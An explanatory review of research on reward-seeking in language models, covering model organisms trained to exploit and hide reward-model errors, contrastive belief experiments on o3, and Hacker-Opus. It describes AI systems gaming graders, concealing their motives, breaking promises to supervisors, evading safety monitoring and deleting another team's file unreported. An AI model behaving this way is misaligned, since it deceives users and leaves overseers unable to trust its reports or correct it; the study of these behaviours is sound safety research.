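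Variety in the training environments changes the outcome if reward-seeking transfers between them and local skills do not. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose reward-seeking answers score 0.1 points more than other answers, start at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and lose their advantage once optimisation pressure (1/β) reaches 20. Training on one environment multiplies their odds by e², raising their frequency to only 0.7%. If four environments contribute equally and every gain transfers fully, the odds grow by e⁸ and the frequency reaches 75%. If reward-seeking starts at one in a million, four environments raise it to just 0.3%, and seven are needed to pass 50%. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also wins above a certain number of environments, and that number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

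The post warns against taking the details seriously, since the result depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. It assumes that reward-seeking helps at first, and that learning to reason about graders in coding tasks makes the same reasoning more likely in conversation. Readers objected that reward-seeking may depend on skills specific to each environment, in which case it might never gain an advantage. They also argued that useful abilities such as arithmetic transfer widely too, so variety in training doesn't specifically favour reward-seeking.

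The toy model also assumes that the policy can work out what earns reward, which is difficult for reward-model errors. A policy might predict that a grader rewards compliments or tidy lists, but it has no reason to predict that one rewards triple spaces. Reward-seeking would therefore have the clearest advantage for predictable errors, and an eager-to-please model would also exploit several of these, such as the rewarding of flattery and agreement.

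### A model built to exploit reward-model errors

An experiment can avoid the guessing problem by telling a model about the errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They were copying an earlier model with a hidden objective, which four teams had investigated in an exercise. Both are model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it.

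The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 reward-model errors, supposedly discovered in a University of Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and to Python code whose variable names break the language's usual style. They also supposedly penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor.

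The next stage trained the model to exploit 46 of the errors. The model wrote six answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts. For four of them, it was given instructions to maximise a reward model's score and an opening line of planning that committed it to exploiting the errors. It wrote the other two without this help. A language model then judged which errors each answer could have exploited and which it did exploit. The reward was the number of errors that met both conditions. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The training answers did not include the planning.

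The researchers used five other errors as a test and removed every training example in which, according to the judge, one of the five applied or an answer exploited it. The one remaining error, a supposed tendency of reward models to give lower scores to answers that acknowledge flaws in RLHF, was the basis for a later stage of training.

### Exploiting the held-out errors

To measure exploitation, the researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of ten errors, five from the training set and all five held-out ones. They chose prompts where the behaviour would be plainly inappropriate. For the chocolate error, for example, they asked for an authentic hummus recipe. DPO increased exploitation of both groups of errors.

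The model had evidently learned something more general from the pairs than a set of separate habits. Such habits cannot easily explain the increase in exploiting the held-out errors, because none of the training examples exploited those errors. Eagerness to please is not a good explanation either, since many of the 52 behaviours would not please anyone.

The outcome depended on the training method. When the researchers used SFT on the high-scoring answers instead of DPO, the model still exploited the trained errors more, but it exploited the held-out errors less than it had after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter was imperfect. If the chocolate error was held out but a few ordinary recipes without chocolate slipped into the training data, SFT would teach the model to imitate those recipes and leave out chocolate. DPO trains on the difference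 between two answers, so a pair in which neither recipe contains chocolate would not teach the model to leave it out. The pair could still teach the model to exploit any other errors that apply.

They did not test this explanation by improving the filter. SFT might also have disrupted more of what the model had learned from the documents. Wang and Bau (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that DPO kept models closer to their starting point than SFT did, although they studied models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning. Either way, the result shows that training on the same high-scoring answers can produce narrow or more general behaviour, depending on how developers use them.

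The held-out test is limited because the model had read about those five errors, even though it had never trained to exploit them. It may have learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents without acquiring reward as an objective. Marks and colleagues describe a language model that was trained on the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. Training a model on descriptions of an assistant's behaviour can therefore lead it to behave that way without any underlying objective.

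### A new preference in a news article

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a preference that the earlier documents had not mentioned, such as for bullet points or certain words. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer followed the new preference. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to, for example, an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A reward-seeking model should follow the preference more often when it belongs to a reward model.

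The Llama model showed only a small difference, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. In the original model organism, which used Anthropic's Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama result therefore gives little support to the claim that the model pursues whatever a reward model favours. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the model learned to exploit the errors described in its documents, including some it had not practised.

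This test may understate reward-seeking, since the model might doubt a single article or not connect it with its own grader. A stronger test would train the model on new documents that reverse some of the original claims. If the model learned that reward models now give chocolate lower scores, and it stopped adding chocolate without being trained to stop, it would be hard to argue that its behaviors are separate habits. Ruling out imitation would still require a control in which the documents report the same change in AI assistants' habits without mentioning reward.

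### From admission to concealment

The model could still talk about the reward-model errors after training on the documents and after DPO. To measure how readily it did so, the researchers had Claude question it in 100 three-turn conversations at each stage of training. In some versions of the test, Claude knew the errors in advance, and in some it could write the beginning of the model's reply. The model often mentioned reward-model errors when questioned.

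The researchers then used DPO again, this time to make the model favour answers that hid its behaviour over answers that revealed it. Admissions then fell to near zero in every version of the test, but the model continued to exploit the errors about as often as before.

In one published example, the model explained photosynthesis, gave the efficiency of some plants both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, and recommended two documentaries. When a user asked why it had included the odds and the recommendations, the version before concealment training attributed this to flaws in the reward models used to train it. The later version replied that it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities and believed the recommendations were valuable.

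The model admitted something in its earlier reply, but it is unclear whether it admitted to having an aim. It denied having explicit rules and described its behaviour as patterns that came from its training data and errors in reward models. A model with only separate habits could say the same after reading the documents. The researchers counted any mention of reward-model errors, so they measured how readily the model disclosed the supposed cause of its behaviour, not whether it reported a goal.

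They also tried two indirect methods of questioning. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it continue a text that describes the assistant from outside. In the original model organism, before the concealment training, the first method produced information about the errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. After the training, both methods essentially failed.

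The replication used 100 samples for each method. If a method works 1.2% of the time, 100 samples will contain no successes about 30% of the time, so the first method may be no less effective on Llama than on the original model. A method that works 11.4% of the time would almost never fail 100 times in a row, so the second method's drop is real. The two projects used different models and different training, so the results don't show which difference caused the drop.

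### A shared internal feature

Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama to break the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the model's replies across their DPO prompts and examined the 20 most active features.

One of these, number 30277, became active where the model exploited very different errors: giving a country's population in parentheses, adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films, urging people to vote, or using lists to compare things. It also responded to mentions of the Oxford study and to descriptions of the errors in the training documents. The researchers conclude that the model had learned an internal representation linking the exploits to the documents.

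This is evidence against completely separate habits, but it doesn't identify what the feature represents. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. That could explain its activity on decimal places, but not on film recommendations or appeals to vote. Based on these observations, the feature could represent either "things that reward models like" or "things in those documents". The researchers do not report switching the feature off to see whether exploitation stopped, so it may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

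The later answers count as concealment only if the model still represents the link between the exploits and reward-model errors. The feature might encode that link, or it might merely mark familiar material. The training examples were lies, because the researchers had instructed the model to hide its behaviour when it wrote them, but a model can learn to produce the same words without intending to hide anything.

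Findings from a model organism may also depend on how researchers built it. Wang and Bau re-examined two public collections of model organisms and found that training had substantially damaged the models' conversation quality and made their reasoning less natural. Measures of this damage predicted how well interpretability methods could recover the planted behaviour. A shared feature in one heavily trained Llama may therefore be weak evidence of what a commercial model would contain.

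Other methods can find traces of planted errors without questioning the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary web text to compare the next-token scores of finetuned models with those of the models they started from. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. These words show what training changed, but not whether the behaviours serve a common aim.

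### What the documents and the judge supplied

Ordinary training doesn't give a policy a list of its reward model's errors. The documents gave Llama that list, along with the claim that all the errors had the same cause. Preferences for chocolate and for unusual variable names have nothing obvious in common, so without the documents, a model that had learned one could hardly infer the other. Then, in the instructions used to generate training answers, the researchers told the model to pursue a high score, so they supplied the aim as well as the information.

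The reward was also much simpler than a real one. A language model counted exploited errors, each worth one point, and gave no credit for a good answer, so adding chocolate to hummus earned a point with no penalty. A real reward model gives errors different weights and mixes them with judgements of quality, so a policy trained on its scores gets a much weaker signal that all the errors belong together. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this design to create a test case for auditors, and it serves that purpose well. Their experiment shows that a language model can learn to exploit a family of errors beyond those it practised, but not that ordinary training would lead it to do so.

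Even before a model is trained on any examples, documents can also make it more inclined to reason about reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on invented texts that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set portrayed Claude as driven to maximise reward, and the other portrayed it as a model that never hacks. The table shows the results for two models on tasks that offered some incentive to cheat.

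| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Largest model in an internal series: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

In the largest model, the reassuring texts made reasoning about reward more common and hacking less common. Some of these texts explained that following the user's intentions was the best way to get reward, so a model could aim to maximise reward and still behave well. A count of bad behaviour alone would not have shown the increase in reasoning about reward.

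More realistic training afterwards greatly weakened the effects. With several methods, the increase in reward-seeking reasoning shrank to less than one percentage point. But the documents could still affect later training. Hu and colleagues took models whose reward-seeking had fallen to very low levels after supervised training and trained them with reinforcement learning in an artificial environment that encouraged hacking. All the models hacked more, and those previously trained on the "Claude hacks" documents reasoned about reward substantially more than the others.

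In the toy model's terms, the documents raised the starting probability of reward-seeking, so reinforcement learning had more reward-seeking to strengthen. The researchers used about 150 million tokens of text on this one theme, far more concentrated than anything in ordinary pretraining. Commercial models also encounter real articles about reward models and their flaws, but we can't tell from this experiment whether such sparse exposure has a similar effect.

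## Whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking

In the Llama experiment, the researchers supplied both the list of reward-model errors and the aim of exploiting them. Testing whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking when nobody plants it requires a model trained for another purpose. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how they changed the model's beliefs about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed in response.

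### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest way to change a model's belief about it, but a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the experiments, includes a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that, although its choice alone would look like loyalty to users.

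The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One is a transcript of a company meeting that focuses on Sam Altman's commitment to double quotation marks in code. Another is a training manual on a fictional European law that requires for-loops in aviation software. The documents describe what the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership prefer, or what European law requires. The researchers tried to exclude any description of AI systems complying, because a model could otherwise copy that behaviour regardless of who had asked for it, which was a weakness of the Llama experiment.

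The beliefs concerned three Python style choices with no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a comprehension, which is a single compact expression, or with a for-loop, which adds the items one by one. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. Code can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first error.

If researchers use documents to teach a model only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and it starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or reading about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to write them. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials on model organisms trained to please a known authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted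 comprehensions. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from these trials whom each model was trying to please.

Setting two authorities against each other removes that ambiguity. If the documents claim that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, a model that writes comprehensions is no longer doing it for the users. A single copy of the model is still not enough, though. If it writes comprehensions 90% of the time, it may be siding with the grader, or it may have written them that often all along. The researchers therefore train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, and calculate

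grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is one style, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader, D is the competing authority, and the subscripts show which style each prefers according to the documents. Each rate is the share of answers that use style f. For example, the copy that believes the grader wants comprehensions might use them in 90% of answers, and the copy that believes the grader wants for-loops might use comprehensions in 20%. The gap would then be 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, because its usual style preferences affect both copies equally, and so would a model that gave both authorities equal weight. A negative gap means that the competing authority has more influence than the grader.

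Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. A move from 90% to 99% is only 9 points but multiplies the odds by 11, whereas a move from 50% to 59% multiplies them by 1.4. For most of its comparisons, the paper therefore uses the gap in log-odds,

Δ_f = logit(first rate) − logit(second rate), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

In the example, this is log 9 − log 0.25, or about 3.6. The log-odds would be infinite if every answer used the style, or none did, so the researchers add one imaginary answer with the style and one without it before calculating each rate.

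### Style choices over the o3 run

The researchers tested four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. All four came from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to compare all six pairings of the four authorities on each of the three style choices, in both directions. Each copy then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

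In the pairings that included the grader, the average gap in its favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. For each of those pairings, the paper reports a 1.000 probability that the increase was real. In the pairings among users, leadership and European law, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The researchers take this to mean that training made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than just more willing to follow any authority it had read about.

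The flat gaps are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because the gap between two equal influences stays at zero even if both grow by the same amount. Suppose documents about the grader shift a model's log-odds by 1, while documents about users and documents about leadership each shift them by 0.5. The gap between grader and users is then 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the gap between users and leadership is zero. If later checkpoints absorb all the documents twice as well, the first gap doubles and the second stays at zero. The researchers observed this pattern, but in this example the grader's influence relative to the others has not changed. They did consider whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason at greater length, and found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the increase.

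The size of the increase also depended on the task. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on ethical dilemmas with a coding component and on exercises from an established programming benchmark.

### Breaking a promise

A preference for the grader's quotation marks is harmless, so the next experiment used a preference that matters. One set of documents described OpenAI's grader as rewarding task completion at all costs and OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty, while the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. They ran each version about 300 times.

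| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion, compared with the opposite belief, roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. The same copies also took a test in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

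The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The large change was in the copy that came to believe the grader rewards honesty, which nearly always kept its promises even though its documents claimed that the leadership wanted the task completed. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that the documents' discussion of honesty made both copies more honest, which is another reason to compare the two copies with each other instead of with the original model.

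These results complicate testing models for honesty. A developer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed that honesty earned reward would see a 9% rate of broken promises and might reasonably consider the model fairly trustworthy. The same model would have had a rate almost ten times as high if it had held a different belief about the grader.

The model may have been recalling advice from the documents, which described situations similar to the promise task, where a constraint blocks the work and an agent can either violate it covertly or admit failure. The experiment also set the grader only against OpenAI's leadership, while the results on style include comparisons between other authorities.

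The motive is sometimes explicit in the model's written reasoning. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled from its documents that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeds. It then predicted that the grader would run unit tests, which check whether code works, and that these would fail if it gave up, so it decided to make the promise and break it. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

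The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, but they also report overall figures for tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts, and based their final action on what they thought the grader would reward in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such an action without having mentioned the grader in its reasoning.

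### How far the measurement can be trusted

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking o3 is, so the researchers checked their method on three models with known aims. These were versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had each trained to please one authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For instance, when the grader-pleasing model was tested with the grader against users, the gap was 81 points in the grader's favour.

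The method worked less well on the other three sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, because ordinary gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and training it to please users had worked least well. The training had still moved it towards users. A change in the gap therefore seems more informative than the gap's absolute size, and the trend across the o3 checkpoints is better supported than any claim about how reward-seeking a single checkpoint is.

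A second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning to hack coding tasks. The researchers who designed the measurement had no part in this training. On the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 33 points for ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model learned less thoroughly from its training, which fits the smaller increase.

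Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about a grader. But learning such tricks would not explain why the hacking models also adopted the Python style the grader favoured, which was unrelated to the hacks they had practised.

The large effect in gpt-oss-120b may partly reflect the model family. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reinforcement learning produced hacking less easily than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to extend hacking from one problem to others. GPT-OSS models did so much more readily in supervised finetuning. The jump from 33 to 86 points may therefore be a poor guide to other models.

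Readers of the o3 study also objected that the preferences attributed to the company's leadership were strange. A chief executive with strong views on quotation marks is not a very credible authority, so a model might ignore him without being especially devoted to its grader. This objection is weaker for the honesty experiment, since it is believable that a company's leaders would want honesty.

The same reader suggested that safety training might have strengthened the checkpoints' deference to OpenAI. That is plausible, and it limits what the study can show about released models. However, gpt-oss-120b, a released model with safety training, also tended to favour the grader.

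Another complaint was that the study examined behaviour without looking inside the network. Pretraining gives a model general concepts of tests and success criteria, and reinforcement learning may strengthen those concepts whenever they lead to higher scores. If the strengthened concepts guide the model's choices, this may be how reward-seeking arises, rather than a rival explanation of the model's behaviour.

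The method may also stop working. One of the researchers told a reader that fake documents might not fool more capable models, whose picture of the world is more coherent. Developers could probably also train current models to notice false beliefs planted this way.

### Signs of grader awareness

Anthropic has looked for related signs inside its own models and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor of the model's internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easily exploited environments differed from those of other environments, and the difference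 grew over training.

A model can recognise that its work will be scored and still do what the user asked, so awareness of a grader is not in itself reward-seeking. In most of the cases Anthropic found in its newer models, the awareness looked like a passive belief. To test whether it affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the corresponding pattern of internal activity while the model worked on coding tasks that were easy to exploit. The model then earned less reward, so the pattern was contributing to its scores.

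The changes were mostly superficial. Some habits of style and presentation that the model's graders encouraged became less common, and the researchers saw no striking increase in misconduct. The pattern was also less active in deployment than in those training environments. These results are some of the most relevant evidence on formatting and turns of phrase, because they link some stylistic habits to a model's internal representation of being graded. But they come only from coding. Making the training environments look more like deployment also changed some of the habits considerably while reducing grader awareness only modestly, so something besides grader awareness must sustain part of the behaviour.

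### A model trained where cheating pays

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment that changed a model's training, rather than its beliefs after training as the o3 study had. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They call the result Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible example of what a real training run might produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent hacking.

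Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and its misconduct then went much further. To steal an answer key in simulated security exercises, it attacked outside systems that it had described as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give dangerous advice when a grader seemed likely to reward it. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The model it was trained from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

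This behaviour depended heavily on whether there was a high score to earn. When Hacker-Opus misbehaved, it wrote reasoning that showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader, or in which misconduct would not have earned a high score, so the researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

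The pattern fits reward-seeking, although a habit could produce something similar. A model that learned to cheat in settings resembling its training environments may stop cheating in settings that look different, whatever it believes about graders. Good behaviour in a test where misconduct earns nothing is also weak evidence about a model's aims, because almost any aim would lead to good behaviour there. The written reasoning supports reward-seeking over habit. Researchers could test this more strictly with the contrastive method, by teaching one copy of Hacker-Opus that its graders penalise the kinds of cheating it practised.

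The researchers found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sought reward beyond the current episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research. A model that cared about later episodes might accept a lower score now to protect its chances of higher scores later. Hacker-Opus appeared to care only about the current task, which makes it less like one of Carlsmith's power-seeking schemers. This conclusion is provisional because a model with longer-term aims would have a reason to pass the tests designed to reveal them.

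### Broader misconduct in an earlier experiment

An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 found wider effects. Researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then gave it reinforcement learning on production coding environments. Its misalignment increased on all six of their evaluations from about the time it started hacking, which they defined as the point when it hacked successfully in more than 2% of episodes. For comparison, they ran the same training with hacking discouraged.

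A broad trait explains the breadth of that change more easily than reward-seeking alone. On the persona account, rewarded cheating could turn the Assistant into a character who misbehaves in other ways too. Hacker-Opus, by contrast, misbehaved mainly where a grader gave it a reason to. But the two experiments used different models, environments and preparation, and nobody has yet isolated the cause of the difference. These two cases therefore don't establish that larger or newer models respond to hacking more narrowly.

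The two experiments also don't show what happens in a training run that a developer has tried to keep free of hacks. The Anthropic researchers chose the 80 environments because a model could cheat in them. They tentatively conclude that hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems. Anthropic's own assessment of incidents involving its models was more guarded. It could not identify a single root cause, and it acknowledged that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

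### Task checks and learned preferences

Most of this evidence concerns graders that check whether a model has completed a task, whereas flattery, padding and goblins came from scores for how much people would like an answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) groups user ratings and unit tests together as imperfect proxies, but the difference between them could matter a great deal to whether a policy pursues its grader's approval.

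A coding task often contains clear signs of how it will be graded. The tests may be in the same folder as the code, and even when they are hidden, a model can predict that the grader will run the program and check its output. Reasoning about the grader is likely to increase the model's reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. A conversation about a broken friendship contains no such signs, so a model would have little to reason from, and being agreeable might get it just as much reward.

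The o3 paper treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the type of task, and it limits its claims to the tasks it tested. It suggests that a model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. It also allows for the reverse, that a chatbot trained on human preferences is most aware of what earns reward in conversation.

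The results on Python style suggest that a policy might well follow its reward model's formatting preferences if it learned them. Late o3 checkpoints tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences even when they believed that users wanted the opposite, and a preference for single quotation marks is as arbitrary as a reward model's preference for bold type. But o3 knew the grader's supposed preferences only because researchers had put them in thousands of documents. The experiments don't show that a policy can work out an obscure preference by itself and then knowingly pursue it.

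The same method could test flattery directly. Researchers would take checkpoints from a run that used a learned reward model and teach one copy of each that graders reward praise while users dislike it. A second copy would learn the opposite, and both would then answer ordinary requests for advice. If the gap in praise between the copies grew over the run, this would suggest that training on human preferences also produces reward-seeking. If both copies praised users equally often, the praise would more likely be a habit, as long as the researchers had confirmed that the copies believed their documents. One of the o3 researchers agreed that the method could be used to study sycophancy, but said that the team had done little to explore such uses.

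### Hacking rates in December 2026

Outsiders can measure how often released models cheat, even if they cannot inspect the training. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in safety tests, publishes results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model acts as an agent in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table combines scores from the tracker with others from the technology site TechCrunch, as relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

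| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The scores vary widely, even among models from one developer. Training a capable model therefore does not have to produce frequent hacking, although the scores do not show whether the better models had cleaner training environments, more effective safety training or some other advantage.

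A model's hacking rate does not measure reward-seeking. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent may have been trying to satisfy a grader, or it may have learned to meet a stated target by the quickest route. A low hacking rate is ambiguous too, because a reward-seeking model that suspected a test for cheating would have good reason not to cheat. The hacking rate also does not estimate how often a model flatters people. Gray Swan measures sycophancy in a separate benchmark, where Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%.

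## Why the behaviour goes undisclosed

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a cover letter. The chatbot makes some suggestions and ends by telling the user that they have a real gift for writing. When the user asks why it ended with praise, the chatbot replies that the letter was unusually strong. The letter was mediocre, and the chatbot praised the user because training with a reward model that overvalued compliments had led it to end most of its feedback with one.

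The chatbot omitted the cause of the praise from its first answer and gave a false cause in its second. It may have been able to report the real cause but was not prompted to (not saying), or it may have had no access to the cause and offered a plausible guess (not knowing). It may also have represented the real cause internally and stated a different one (denying), and only this would be deception. Four features of training and of language models can leave the cause undisclosed, and several may operate at once.

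### Explanations earn nothing

A reward model scores text, so a policy that praises only good letters and one that praises every letter get the same score if they write the same compliment about a good letter. Adding a sentence that explains where the compliment came from would raise the score only if the reward model happened to reward such explanations.

At the optimum, a feature that doesn't affect the reward model's score is as common as it was before training on that score. People who compliment a letter rarely explain their incentives for giving the compliment. A language model that learned from human text therefore almost never discloses such incentives at first, and training on the score doesn't change this.

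This is enough to explain the chatbot's first answer, and it involves no deception, just as a chatbot deceives no one by not explaining its choice of punctuation. It explains the second answer less well, because a direct question requires some reply, and a grader may prefer one reply to another.

### Admissions that lose points

"Your letter was strong" is pleasant and fits the earlier compliment. "I tend to end with praise because it scored well in training" undermines that compliment. Suppose the chatbot gives the second reply 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores it half a point lower than the first. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives it only 3.3% of the time. The scores have made admissions rare, even though nobody set out to reward denial.

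Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found a penalty of this kind. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told the model not to use them. Replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, so the model had been using the book's solutions, but its answers rarely disclosed this. A reward model from the Skywork family scored correct answers lower if they disclosed using the book. Its input was only the prompt and the answer, so it couldn't detect whether the other correct answers had used the book too.

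The researchers then had this reward model pick the best of 16 answers. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of answers in which the model admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of the extra accuracy did not come from copying, since the gap between accuracy with and without the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The fall in admissions is weak evidence of less candour, because admissions were rare from the start and the fall amounts to only two or three answers on 254 test problems.

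The other task gives clearer evidence. The model had to complete a sentence with a male or female pronoun, and the prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. With best-of-16 selection, naming a profession raised the rate of stereotyped choices by 20.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 without selection. Admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

The effect also depended on the reward model. Ferreira and colleagues measured the share of answers that were stereotyped only when the sentence named a profession and that did not acknowledge the profession's influence. This share rose from 13.7% to 20.8% after DPO on one reward model's preferences, but was almost unchanged, at 13.2%, with another's.

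In both tasks, admitting the behaviour meant admitting to breaking an explicit instruction, which many graders would mark down. The cover-letter chatbot broke no such instruction, so graders might penalise its admission less. A model can stop admitting a behaviour and still continue it, as Sheshadri and colleagues showed when they trained their Llama model to hide what it was doing.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

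Training can also make a false reason more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human raters. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgements.

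The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different reward models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which imitated how raters tended to check programs. With each of these three rewards, training barely improved correctness, but raters approved more of the output.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
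|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A rater who guessed between the two answers would approve about half of the wrong ones, so raters who read the trained model's arguments did worse than they would have by guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because on the programming task raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

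The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed simple tests. In one published comparison, its program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to find because the code was laid out more clearly.

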